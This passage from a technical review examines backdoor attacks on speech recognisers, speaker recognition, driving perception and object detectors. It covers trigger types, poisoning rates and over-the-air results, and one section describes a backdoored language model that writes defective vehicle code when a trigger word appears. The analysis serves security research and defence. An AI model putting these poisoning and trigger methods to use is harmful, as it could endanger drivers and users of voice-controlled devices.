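Clean accuracy hardly changed in most cases. On ten words, the small convolutional network scored 90.13% without a backdoor and 90.14% with 80 altered recordings. The largest loss was on 30 words, where the large network's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.5% on average, with wide variation between runs.

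The conversion to 44,100 samples probably made the attack look easier than it is. The original recordings have nothing above 8 kHz, and raising the sampling rate can't add the missing sounds. With standard settings, about a quarter of the 40 bands would therefore be almost empty in every clean clip, and the tone would be the only signal the networks received at the top of the range. Recordings made at 44.1 kHz would also contain hissing consonants, jingling keys and electrical noise at those frequencies.

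### The test on a phone

Koffas and colleagues then put a backdoored model into an Android app that recognises ten words. They used the small convolutional network and their strongest settings (80 altered recordings and a one-second tone). The app recorded one-second clips and displayed any word the model gave a probability of at least 50%.

The researchers played the tone from a laptop and from cheap home cinema speakers, with the phone right next to the source or 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres away. The room was silent in one experiment, while in the other somebody spoke the nine words other than the target as the tone played. They repeated each set-up 15 times.

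The backdoor worked only in silence, because the tone was too weak to be detected over a voice. When the laptop played the tone, the backdoor worked well only if the phone was right beside the laptop. When the home cinema speakers played it, the backdoor worked more than 80% of the time at up to 1 metre. If each repetition was one clip, "more than 80%" means at least 13 out of 15, and 13 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 98%.

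In the software tests, the tone made the model classify one spoken word as another. On the phone, it produced a command when nobody had spoken. This is a different attack, but an attacker could still use it to give a device a command that nobody hears. A good control would be to count how often the same app displays "off" in a silent room with no tone.

Koffas and colleagues expect better equipment to make the attack stronger. People can't hear the tone, so an attacker can turn it up a long way. But sound spreads out as it travels, so reaching a phone at 4 metres as strongly as one at 1 metre takes 16 times the power. At high volume, the researchers also noticed a faint click at the start of altered recordings. Switching any tone on abruptly produces other frequencies for an instant, some of them audible.

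### Why most recognisers can't record the tone

A device that takes $f_s$ samples per second can represent only frequencies below $f_s/2$. Sampling a tone of frequency $f$ gives the numbers

$$x_n = \sin\left(\frac{2\pi f n}{f_s}\right)$$

If $f$ changes by $f_s$, the angle changes by $2\pi n$, a whole number of turns, so the samples stay the same. At 16,000 samples per second, a 21 kHz tone therefore gives the same samples as a tone at 21 − 16 = 5 kHz. To prevent this, recording equipment normally filters out frequencies above $f_s/2$ before it samples.

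A recogniser that samples at 16 kHz cannot capture frequencies above 8 kHz. The 21 kHz tone needs more than 42,000 samples per second, so Koffas and colleagues used 44,100. They acknowledge that 16 kHz is the preferred rate for speech recognition, but note that public speech-to-text services also accept higher rates.

Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, met this limit when comparing ultrasound with other triggers. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a 21 kHz tone succeeded 14.58% of the time on one network trained on Speech Commands and 2.45% on another, while every other trigger they tried on these networks reached at least 96%. On a dataset of recordings of people eating, the same tone reached 99.79%. Xin and colleagues attribute the low rates to Speech Commands' 16 kHz sampling rate. Elsewhere the paper lists Speech Commands at 44.1 kHz and the eating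 sounds at 16 kHz, but only a 16 kHz rate for Speech Commands fits both the attack results and Warden's dataset.

A later comparison seems to contradict this. In *SPBA*, Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) repeated the ultrasonic attack on Speech Commands with four networks and reported success rates of 96.9% to 97.8%. Presumably they either converted the recordings to a higher sampling rate, as Koffas and colleagues did, or generated the tone at 16 kHz without a filter. The second method would have produced a 5 kHz tone, which people hear very well.

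An attacker can get round the limit with a flaw in the microphone itself. Besides the signal $s$, a microphone's output contains a small part that depends on its square:

$$v = a\,s + b\,s^2$$

If $s$ consists of two inaudible tones, at 25 and 30 kHz, squaring it multiplies one by the other, and

$$\cos A \cos B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos(A-B) + \cos(A+B)\right]$$

The first term is a tone at 30 − 25 = 5 kHz. It arises inside the microphone, before any filtering, so a device that samples at 16 kHz records it although nothing was audible in the room. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) describes a backdoor attack that uses this effect. The attacker adds to the training data the audible sound that a microphone would produce from the ultrasound, and later plays the ultrasound itself. This requires an ultrasonic loudspeaker, and the strength of the effect varies between microphones.

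### What a loudspeaker and a room add

A trigger in the normal hearing range avoids the sampling limit but still has to cross the room. The microphone then records roughly

$$y(t) = s(t) + (h * \delta)(t - t_0) + n(t)$$

where $s$ is the speech, $\delta$ the trigger, $t_0$ the moment when the trigger starts and $n$ the background noise. The function $h$ describes what the loudspeaker and the room do to the trigger, and the star means that every instant of the trigger reappears as a series of fading echoes.

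The start time is a problem because the attacker doesn't know when the user will speak or where the device will cut the sound into clips. A trigger placed at the start of every training clip may start halfway through a real one or be cut off at its end. In *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that their attack became much less effective when the trigger's position differed from those used in training. Triggers pasted into pictures have the same weakness.

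Echoes blur the trigger in time. Sound travels about 343 metres per second, so a reflection whose path is 7 metres longer than the direct one arrives about 20 milliseconds later. In a spectrogram with a column every 10 milliseconds, the echo of a 20-millisecond click appears two columns to the right, directly beside the original. A room with bare walls adds many more echoes. Small loudspeakers also reproduce low frequencies poorly, so some of the trigger may be lost in playback.

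*Audio-domain position-independent backdoor attack via unnoticeable triggers* (2022) addresses these problems during training. The attacker inserts the trigger at random moments, so that the network learns to respond wherever it occurs, and simulates the distortions of playback through the air. The attacker also makes the trigger resemble an ordinary background sound. The method adjusts the trigger and the network together, so the attacker must control the training. The abstract reports an average success rate of over 99% in both digital and physical tests, on voice command and speaker recognition.

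Yao and colleagues got lower figures when they repeated this attack on Speech Commands. With 300 to 350 altered recordings, it succeeded 93.6% to 94.6% of the time and changed clean accuracy by 2.7 to 3.6 percentage points, which a careful user might notice. However, they were comparing it with their own attack, and an attack that depends on tuning may do worse when run by people who didn't design it.

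Zhang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2022 attack, set out to make a trigger that people can't hear at all. They treated the spectrogram as a picture and used a Fourier transform to split it into stripe patterns, from broad to fine. One such pattern can cover the whole picture while adding very little at any one point.

In a preliminary test on ten words, the researchers kept only 0.5% of each spectrogram's components, all from the fine end. The network still named 46.1% of the words correctly, compared with 88.9% for full spectrograms and 10% for guessing, although the peak strength of the sound had fallen by more than 90%. Networks can evidently use details too faint to matter to a listener.

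To build the trigger, the researchers added stripe patterns one at a time to the input of a clean network and measured how much each one changed the output. They chose the patterns with the largest effect, then adjusted them so that the sound stayed below the background noise at every frequency. During training, they spread the trigger over all possible positions and simulated echoes and other distortions. The sound lies between 0 and 8 kHz, so an ordinary phone or laptop can play it and a recogniser sampling at 16 kHz can record it.

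Zhang and colleagues report that altering about 2% of the training data produced attack success rates of more than 98.2% with digital triggers and 81.0% over the air, across tests on 10 and 30 command words and on 50 and 60 speakers. Clean accuracy fell by less than 1.72%.

They give the trigger's signal-to-noise ratio as below −3.54 decibels, with the trigger as the signal and the background as the noise. Converted to a ratio of powers, this is

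$$10^{-3.54/10} \approx 0.44$$

so the trigger has at most 44% of the power of the background noise. Whether people can hear it depends on the room. If a bedroom at night is 10 decibels quieter than the room for which the attacker set the volume, the same trigger has up to 4.4 times the power of the noise and may well be audible. The attacker can turn it down, but then it is also weaker relative to the user's voice.

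The drop from 98.2% to 81.0% may have occurred because the trigger had to be inaudible. The 2022 trigger could be louder because it only had to sound harmless, and it had no reported loss over the air.

### Rain, whistles and cicadas

Another way to avoid suspicion is to use a familiar sound as the trigger. Xin and colleagues took recordings of rain, a whistle and a bird call from open collections and added them to clips of ten words from Speech Commands. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack succeeded 99.2% to 99.9% of the time on a convolutional network and 96.1% to almost 100% on an LSTM. Clean accuracy barely changed on the convolutional network but fell by up to 2.2 points on the LSTM, with the largest drop when rain was the trigger.

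The attack also worked in weaker forms. A poisoning rate of 2% gave success rates above 90% on both networks, as did a trigger lasting only a tenth of a second. With the rain at a tenth of its original amplitude, the success rate stayed above 85%.

In almost all of these tests, the attacker adds a downloaded clip to the recording, apparently the same clip in training and testing. The figures therefore measure how well a network recognises one clip of rain. They don't measure how the backdoor would respond to real rain, which sounds different on a roof than on leaves.

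In a test closer to real use, Xin and colleagues recorded people speaking while cicadas sang in the background and used these recordings as poisoned examples. They report that the success rate remained high. Live cicadas vary more than a downloaded clip does, but they would still have sounded much alike if the training and test recordings came from the same place on the same summer days.

Xin and colleagues count accidental activation as an advantage, because the weather sets off the backdoor and nobody has to carry a loudspeaker to the device. They say common sounds such as rain activate the backdoor more often than rare ones such as thunder, but also make it easier to discover. They didn't measure how often accidental activation would happen.

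Suppose a kitchen device receives 20 commands a day, rain is audible there 5% of the time, and the sound of rain always triggers the backdoor. The device would then recognise about one command a day as the attacker's word. Within a week, the household would have seen about seven errors, all during rain and all with the same wrong word. They might blame the noise, since rain also makes recognisers without a backdoor less accurate, but those recognisers would not keep producing the same wrong word.

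This estimate depends heavily on how narrowly the network has learned the sound. A backdoor that responds only to the downloaded clip would almost never be triggered by chance, but one that responds to any hiss would also react to a shower, a frying pan or an untuned radio, and somebody would probably notice it during ordinary testing. A backdoor useful to an attacker has to fall between these extremes, and success rates measured with an added clip don't show whether it does.

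The idea also extends beyond keyword spotters. *Hidden in Plain Sound* applies environmental sounds to Whisper, a model that transcribes whole sentences.

### Converted and generated voices

Attacks that change the voice need no background sound. Around 2023, researchers began to use voice conversion, software that makes a recording sound as if another person had spoken it. The attacker picks one voice as the trigger, converts some training recordings to it and gives them all the same false label. The network then learns to label commands in that voice as "stop", for example, even when the spoken word is "right" or "go".

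Yao and colleagues tested such an attack on four networks trained on Speech Commands. It succeeded 99.8% to almost 100% of the time with 250 to 300 altered recordings, which is about 0.3% of the training data if they used the full dataset. A related attack that raises the pitch did equally well with 300 to 350. Both attacks changed clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Attacks that added noises needed more recordings or changed clean accuracy more, probably because a changed voice still sounds like clean speech and interferes less with learning the words.

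Their own attack, SPBA, uses a speech language model, a program that speaks a written text with the voice and emotion of a short reference recording. The attacker transcribes some of the training recordings, has the program speak the same words in a chosen style, and attaches the false label to the results. The styles were female, male and angry voices, and a larger version also used sad and happy ones.

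Several triggers in one network compete with each other and with the ordinary task. Without a remedy, Yao and colleagues needed 750 to 1,250 altered recordings and reached only 96.4% to 98.8%. They therefore changed the training program. Each task $i$ has its own loss $\mathcal{L}_i$, and the gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}_i$ gives the direction in which the weights would have to change. The program looks for shares $\lambda_i$ that solve

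$$\min_{\lambda} \left\| \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla \mathcal{L}_i \right\|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1,\ \lambda_i \geq 0$$

The resulting step improves every task a little, if such a step exists, so that no trigger gains at the expense of the others. With this change, 300 to 500 altered recordings in total were enough for success rates of 99.2% to 99.95%. But the change requires control of the training, so an attacker who can only supply data is limited to the weaker version.

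Ten listeners rated the generated speech 3.98 out of 5 on average, close to the 4.12 for clean recordings and better than the 3.72 for speech with raised pitch. Someone checking the training data by ear would probably find nothing odd about the sound, but might notice that the word doesn't match its label.

It is less clear what the networks had learned. Both women and men recorded Speech Commands, so a network that gave the attacker's answer to every female voice would have failed on a large share of the clean test. Because clean accuracy changed by less than one point, the trigger must have been narrower, either the particular voices in the reference recordings or traces that the speech program leaves in everything it generates. Yao and colleagues made the test recordings with the same program, so it is still unknown whether a real angry person would set off the backdoor.

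When the trigger is a converted voice, someone who can play "right" to a device in that voice could usually play "stop" instead and would need no backdoor. The backdoor helps only if the word has to sound harmless to people in the room, or if an ordinary user happens to have a voice close enough to the trigger. In *Pmeta-TLA*, the attacker has broken into the server that runs the model and alters users' recordings there. An attacker with that much access could often change the model's answer directly.

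The timbre attack in *Pmeta-TLA* is meant to be harder to detect. If an attacker converts the voice throughout a recording, speaker-recognition software can detect the change. Huang and colleagues instead convert only a selected stretch, so most of the recording keeps the original speaker's timbre. They report that a single trigger of this kind performs about as well as earlier attacks. They also train the network to learn further triggers quickly, with small changes to its weights, so that the attacker can add another voice if a defender blocks one.

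### Attacks that keep the correct label

False labels are the weak point of all these attacks, so Xin and colleagues also tried a clean-label version with the sound of rain as the trigger. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against the convolutional network at a poisoning rate of 5%, but needed a higher rate against the LSTM.

That 5% of the training set is 1,000 recordings, and all of them have to come from one class. If the ten words are about equally common, the training set has around 2,000 recordings of each, so the attacker altered roughly half of the recordings labelled with the target word, which is more than one volunteer among thousands could do.

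*DRL-CLBA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a more elaborate attack from the same group as *Pmeta-TLA*, uses the network's feature vector $h(x)$, a list of numbers that the early layers compute from a recording $x$ and the last layers turn into a word. The attacker hides a trigger in a recording of "stop" and notes its feature vector $h^*$. They then alter a recording of "go" until its feature vector is close to $h^*$, while it still sounds like "go". In training, the network learns to classify recordings with feature vectors near $h^*$ as "go". When the attacker later hides the trigger in a new recording of "stop", its feature vector is also close to $h^*$, so the network classifies it as "go".

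A reinforcement learning program searches for the alterations. It tries small changes and receives a reward after each:

$$r = -\lambda_1 \|h(x) - h^*\| - \lambda_2 \|x - x_{\text{go}}\| + \lambda_3 \, \mathbb{1}[f(x) = \text{go}]$$

The first term rewards a description close to $h^*$, the second keeps the altered recording $x$ close to the original $x_{\text{go}}$, and the last adds a bonus if a classifier $f$ still recognises the word. Earlier attacks of this type needed the network's full gradients. This one is meant to work without them, but the attacker still needs descriptions from the target network or a similar one. Huang and colleagues report a high success rate on three datasets and four networks.

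*DRL-CLBA* uses a separate network to hide a trigger in the speech and fit it to each recording. Because the trigger is different for every recording, it is harder to spot. This also makes the attack difficult to carry out in a room, since the attacker would have to know how a word sounds before the user has finished saying it. An attacker who can edit the recording before it reaches the classifier doesn't have this problem.

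### Recognising the speaker

Some voice assistants also check who is speaking, and the classifiers that do this can be backdoored too. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used clicks from pens, keyboards and computer mice as triggers, each 220 milliseconds long and placed at a random moment. Each click makes the model identify the speaker as one particular person, whoever is speaking. The model had 5,994 possible speakers to choose from, all from VoxCeleb2, a large public collection of voice recordings.

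With one click and one target, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.85%. With 50 clicks for 50 targets, it used a poisoning rate of 16.6% and succeeded 60% to 69% of the time on average, depending on the volume. The 95.04% in the paper's abstract is the success rate of the most successful of those 50 clicks. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by about one percentage point from 92.2%.

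The model almost never predicted the target of a different click. When the researchers used a single click for 20 targets, the model predicted the intended one in 5% of cases, the same rate as choosing among the 20 at random.

Louder clicks made the attack more successful. In a model trained with clicks of varying loudness, the single-target attack succeeded 84.8% of the time when the click had half the power of the speech and 93.3% when it had twice the power, though a click that loud is easy to notice.

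Many devices instead check whether a voice matches the one that the owner registered. The owner's voice is not in the training data, so the attacker has to target a training speaker who sounds like the owner. Fortier and colleagues found success rates above 90% for several, but not all, pairs of very similar speakers. When they reused targets chosen in advance, most rates were below 20%. They conclude that such attacks have limited effect under realistic conditions.

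### Digital and over-the-air results side by side

| Attack | Digital trigger | Over the air | Set-up over the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic tone, Koffas and colleagues | Up to 100% | Over 80% in silence, failure during speech | One phone, home cinema speakers, up to 1 metre |
| Ordinary-sounding trigger, position-independent attack | Over 99% | Over 99% | Commands and speaker recognition |
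| Trigger below the noise, Zhang and colleagues | 98.2% | 81.0% | Commands and speaker recognition |
| Rain, whistle or bird call, Xin and colleagues | 96–100% | Reported as high | Voices recorded among live cicadas |
| Generated voices, Yao and colleagues | 99.2–99.95% | No test | – |
| One click, Fortier and colleagues | 85–97% | No test | – |
| Fifty clicks, Fortier and colleagues | 60–69% on average | No test | – |

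The two papers from 2025 report no over-the-air test. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that recorded or acoustically played triggers could lower their success rates. Yao and colleagues could have run such a test fairly easily, because their trigger is a complete spoken word that any loudspeaker can play. A synthetic voice loses some detail when it is played through a loudspeaker and recorded in a room. If the networks had learned traces of the program that generated the voice, those traces would be the most likely to disappear.

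## What a triggered error would do in a vehicle or a voice-controlled device

A wrong label causes harm only if the rest of the car or device acts on it. Researchers have shown some of the steps from wrong label to harm on real vehicles and others in simulation. For backdoored sign classifiers, the last step, from a misread sign to a crash, is still an assumption. In the closest real-world tests, a small robot car left its lane and a larger vehicle drove into cardboard boxes.

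### From a wrong label to a wrong action

If a backdoor makes the detector miss a stop sign, the tracker has no sign to follow, the driving software doesn't slow the car, and the car enters the junction at full speed unless the driver brakes. The table traces four such errors. Its last column gives the best evidence that a backdoored vision model ultimately causes the wrong action.

| Error | Possible result | What can interrupt it | Evidence |
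|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign missed | The car enters a junction without slowing | An earlier sighting in memory, a map, the driver | Only supposed |
| Speed limit misread | The car speeds up or brakes for no reason, if its cruise control follows signs | A map, the distance to the car ahead, the driver | Only supposed |
| Pedestrian or cyclist missed | The car does not brake | Tracking, radar or LiDAR, the driver | Shown as far as the planned path, without a moving car |
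| Lane lost or shifted | The car steers out of its lane | Earlier lane positions, a map, the driver | Shown on a small robot car |

Some of these safeguards may be missing in practice. Wang and colleagues found no evidence in manuals or on websites that 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition use anything besides the camera to read signs. Radar and LiDAR measure shape and distance, so they can detect a pedestrian but not the number on a speed limit sign.

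A backdoor can also cause harm by changing the size of the box drawn around an object, even when the label is right. *ShrinkBox* (2025) attacks a system that draws boxes around the traffic ahead and warns the driver to brake. In the example camera used earlier (1,920 pixels across 60 degrees), a car 1.8 metres wide and 30 metres away appears about 100 pixels wide. If a backdoor shrinks the box to 80 pixels and the software estimates distance from width alone, it puts the car at 37 metres. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the warning then comes about half a second late.

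### How many frames the trigger must win

A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second, so a sign readable from 60 metres stays in view for about 4.3 seconds, or 130 frames at 30 frames per second. The software's rule for accepting a sign as real determines in how many of these frames the trigger has to hide the sign. The table gives the chance of hiding a sign for the whole approach under three simple rules, assuming the trigger works independently in each frame.

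| Frames in which the trigger works | One true reading is enough | Three true readings in a row | True readings in at least half the frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Under 0.001% | 0.002% | 47% |
| 80% | Under 0.001% | 43% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | Under 0.001% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 27% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An attack with the same 90% success rate can thus be almost certain to fail or almost certain to succeed. Making a false sign appear is much easier under the first two rules. A trigger that works in only half the frames will almost always produce three false readings in a row at some point.

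Errors in real video frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames look alike and failures cluster at certain distances. The Post-it note from the earlier example is less than 4 pixels wide until the car is about 32 metres away. By then the sign has been in view for two seconds, or 60 frames, and software that needs only a few correct readings has already identified the sign. A trigger would have to be about 14 centimetres wide to span 4 pixels at 60 metres.

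### Stickers on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues provide the best measurements on cars that people can buy. They tested four of the following five models and listed the other as a decoy to protect the manufacturers: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They used stop signs and 25 mph signs, and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Only two of 30 combinations of sticker, substitute model, car and sign worked (6.67%).

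The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by the five brands, including the decoy brand.

They suggest that the cars' long memory for signs was a major reason for the failures. To estimate its effect, they divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If $f_j$ is the attack's success rate in stretch $j$, the chances of hiding a real sign and of making a false one appear are

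$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{false}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1-f_j), \qquad m = \frac{d}{v\,t}$$

where $d$ is the distance at which the sign becomes readable, $v$ the car's speed and $t$ the time needed to store a sign. They applied the first formula to three published sticker attacks on stop signs, measured outdoors on the models for which the stickers were designed. They averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

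| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB also has a version that makes a false stop sign appear. It worked in only about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but its estimated success rate over the approach was 87.6%.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), found a similar effect in a complete driving system. One attack worked only about 4% of the time between 10 and 15 metres from the sign. A car at 25 mph covers that stretch in less than half a second, but the detections made in that time were enough for the tracker to keep the sign, and the car never ran it.

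However, memory can't fully explain why attacks failed on commercial cars. The one car without the long memory resisted all six attacks on it, while both successful attacks were on a car that had it. The low speed probably mattered too. At 5 mph a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 50 km/h, so the stickers had to work for much longer than they would on a road.

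These tests all used adversarial examples rather than backdoors. The effect of memory should also apply to backdoors, but the 6.67% figure should not, because a backdoor doesn't need to transfer from a substitute model. The estimates in the table are a better guide, since they assume the attacker has full access to the model.

Many sign backdoors make the classifier misread a sign rather than miss it. Wang and colleagues didn't test misreadings, but they point out that the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. A small sticker that becomes legible only at 30 metres is too late if the first reading stays, but it takes effect if the last reading counts, because that is when the sticker looks largest. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving, which at least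 shows that a wrong speed limit can get through a production system.

### Vehicles that act on the error

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle acts on the model's output, and its movement changes what the camera records next. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) reports the clearest such test of a backdoored vision model. A small robot car drove along an indoor track at 1 km/h, using a lane detector trained to shift the lane lines when it detected mud-coloured spots. The researchers tried two camera angles and a brighter light, with 20 runs for each combination.

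| Condition | Runs in which the robot left its lane |
|---|---|
| Clean road and lens | 5–10% |
| Mud stickers on the road | 90–95% |
| Dirt on up to 10% of the lens | 75–85% |

All 180 runs used the backdoored model, so they don't show how often mud alone would cause errors in a model without the backdoor. The stickers were the size of an A4 sheet, which is large on a track for a toy-sized car. The car also had no driver or second system to correct the steering.

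There is less evidence from larger vehicles. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) tested lane backdoors with cameras on a ground robot and a Baidu Apollo car on real roads. The robot's model mistook a right turn for a left turn, but the paper shows its road results as pictures of the predicted lanes and gives no crash rate. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports a success rate of 57% on 100 photographs with real traffic cones, but no vehicle acted on the model's predictions.

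A larger vehicle did hit something in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024). The backdoor was in a language model that turns a driver's instructions into code for the vehicle. The attacker altered half of the example programs given to the model as guidance. If an instruction contained a word such as "slowly", the model wrote code with a hidden defect that took effect when the camera detected a picture of a dog in a helmet.

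The researchers tested an autonomous vehicle in an enclosed zone, instructing it to go straight slowly and stop behind a box. It hit the cardboard boxes in 8 of 10 runs with the picture present and in none of 10 without it. With only ten runs, the true collision rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle began to warn and brake in the last half second. The paper gives 2.5 seconds as the average reaction time of human drivers, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres.

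This test shows that a vehicle's other systems may react too late to prevent a collision. A backdoored classifier could plausibly cause the same collision by missing the box, but the test doesn't demonstrate this.

A vehicle's other sensors can also fail to correct an error. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes malicious code hidden in a LiDAR sensor's firmware, which an attacker triggers from about 30 metres away. On an autonomous military-style vehicle with unmodified driving software, the code erased an obstacle from the LiDAR data, and the vehicle drove into the obstacle. The cameras were working normally, but the software apparently relied mainly on LiDAR for the shape of obstacles. A backdoor in a camera model might therefore affect that vehicle less than a vehicle that relies mainly on cameras.

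Simulation allows researchers to count crashes without risk:

- *Don't Watch Me* (2022) measures how often and how soon a backdoored driving policy crashes in three simulated traffic scenarios. The trigger is a particular way of driving by a nearby vehicle.
- *Bait and Switch* (2020) uses the CARLA driving simulator to attack a traffic light classifier. The attacker puts up billboards that match the state of each light while the developer collects new training data, and later swaps the pictures.
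- *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a model that predicts the next video frames, so that riders disappear from the predicted future. A second model then plans to keep going where it should yield. The trigger works more reliably when it appears in all four input frames than in only some of them. The researchers did not measure collisions in a closed loop.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) reports closed-loop tests of false sensor data shared between cars, without a backdoor. In the CARLA simulator, a false obstacle caused needless braking on 9 of 12 roads and slowed the car by 11.7 km/h on average. When the attack moved a stopped vehicle out of the lane in the data, the car braked late in 4 of 10 cases. A backdoor that shifts an object's bounding box could produce similar false data, but its harm would also depend on the road and the timing.

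### Overloading or blinding the detector

A backdoor can also cause harm by slowing the detector. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents two attacks that affect the whole picture, wherever the trigger is. SPONGE slows the detector by flooding its output with false objects, and BLINDING makes the detector treat everything as background. Both require control of the training program but leave the labels unchanged.

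SPONGE exploits non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. During training the attacker adds three goals for pictures with the trigger:

1. The detector should treat more regions as objects.
2. It should be more confident about their classes, so that the boxes pass the filter for weak detections.
3. It should draw smaller boxes, which overlap less, so that fewer count as duplicates.

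Non-maximum suppression then has many more boxes to compare. The standard method compares them in pairs, so the work grows at most with the square of their number, not factorially as stated in the paper. It takes up to 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and up to about 50 million for 10,000.

The next table shows the measured time per image for detectors trained on COCO. The last two columns give the number of images each detector could process at that speed in the 4.3 seconds the example sign is in view.

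| Detector and processor | Honest model | SPONGE with trigger | Images in 4.3 s, honest | Images in 4.3 s, SPONGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, RTX 4090 graphics card | 5.1 ms | 114.3 ms | 130 (camera's limit) | 38 |
| YOLOv5, ordinary processor | 99.3 ms | 691.2 ms | 43 | 6 |
| Faster R-CNN, RTX 4090 graphics card | 77.0 ms | 753.8 ms | 56 | 6 |

Zhang and colleagues report that processing takes 7 to 10 times as long on average, but for YOLOv5 on a graphics card, the set-up closest to real-time use, it takes 22 times as long. The average is lower because the much longer times on an ordinary processor dominate it. With Faster R-CNN, a car at 50 km/h would travel more than 10 metres between results.

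SPONGE also makes the results useless. It cut Faster R-CNN's mean average precision on pictures with the trigger from 33.2 to 0.4, while BLINDING cut it to 6.6. A low score doesn't prove that most objects vanished, as Dunnett and colleagues showed for another attack.

The delays were measured on real hardware, but no vehicle acted on the output, so the harm on a road is only assumed. Driving software can watch for late results and slow the car or alert the driver when results stop arriving. A detector that suddenly reports thousands of objects is also easy to notice. BLINDING is harder to catch, because its output can look like an empty road. The camera tests were done at distances of 1 to 5 metres, and a car at 50 km/h travels 5 metres in 0.36 seconds. In those tests, a real basketball worked as the trigger in most positions, but in only about 40% of frames at the farthest one.

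### False, swapped and ignored voice commands

A voice trigger has to fool the classifier fewer times than a trigger on a road sign. A command word lasts less than a second and the device usually acts on it at once, whereas a vehicle can classify an approaching sign repeatedly over the 130 frames in which it appears. An attacker can also try again. If a trigger works 81% of the time over the air, as in one experiment described earlier, at least one of two independent attempts succeeds 96% of the time.

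A triggered error can make a voice-controlled device recognise a false command, meaning one that nobody gave. Koffas and colleagues demonstrated this on a real phone, whose app displayed a command word in a silent room. An error can also swap commands, so that the user says "stop" and the device recognises "go". Researchers have achieved this with edited recordings and, less often, through a loudspeaker. An attacker could also make a device ignore a command by training the classifier to label it "silence" or "unknown word", which should be no harder than training it to give any other false answer. No such attack was reported in the experiments described above.

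In all these experiments the result was a word and not an action, so the following harms are only supposed:

- **Cars.** Voice commands mostly control navigation, calls and heating. A swapped command could distract the driver, but it would not normally steer or brake.
- **Homes.** A false "off" could switch off a heater or an alarm, and a false "on" could start an appliance in an empty house. A spoken confirmation would reveal the error if somebody is there to hear it.
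- **Clinical devices.** A voice-controlled camera holder could move the wrong way during an operation. The surgeon would see this on the screen and could take over by hand.
- **Industrial devices.** An ignored "stop" could injure a worker whose hands are not free. A physical emergency stop button limits this danger because it doesn't depend on speech recognition.

A user who notices that a command failed will usually repeat it. Repeating the command works if the trigger was a short click, but not if it was the sound of rain, which continues during the second attempt.

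The vehicle that hit the boxes is the closest case to a command causing physical harm, because the driver's wording was half of the trigger, although the instructions were apparently typed rather than spoken. In a test on a small robot, misspellings of "slowly" still set off the backdoor 83% of the time on average, and similar words that the attacker had not used in training worked in over 75% of cases. A user could therefore supply that half of the trigger by accident.

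### Simpler sabotage

For a single attack on one junction or on a voice device in one home, a backdoor is usually a worse choice than simpler methods. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can remove, turn or cover it in a few minutes without access to any model, and this works on every car and every human driver. Printing a false speed limit sign is just as easy. An attacker close enough to a voice device to play a trigger can often play the command itself.

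A physical trigger has to be present wherever the attack is meant to work, which weakens the usual argument that a backdoor can act on a whole fleet. A model from one supplier may run in millions of cars, but a sticker on one sign affects only the cars that pass it, much as removing that sign would. Drivers still see a normal sign, however, so nobody reports it as missing. The fleet argument is stronger for sounds that a broadcast can carry into many homes. It is also stronger for natural triggers such as mud or rain, which can occur in many places without the attacker, although the attacker has little control over when they occur.

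A triggered error sometimes leaves traces. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, one version of the LiDAR attack caused an emergency stop that was indistinguishable from a harmless fault. But the researchers who drove a vehicle into boxes later found in its recorded data that the camera system had identified the trigger picture in all eight runs that ended in a collision, and in no others. A car that stores its camera images can preserve the same kind of evidence, and the backdoor stays in the model until somebody replaces the model. Investigators would still have to suspect the model and know what to look for, so the attack would be harder to detect than a missing stop sign.

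## Detection before deployment: checking the training data and the model

Developers can look for a backdoor in the training data or the finished model before release, so that they don't have to reconstruct it later from a car's recordings. Methods for both have done very well against the triggers they were designed to detect, but most failed against some other kind. One scanner for object detectors classified 94% of models correctly in one evaluation but found none of the backdoors in another.

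### Outliers in the training data

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, both published in 2018, are methods for finding altered training examples. To use either one, a developer needs the complete labeled training set and a network trained on it, so neither helps someone who downloads a finished model.

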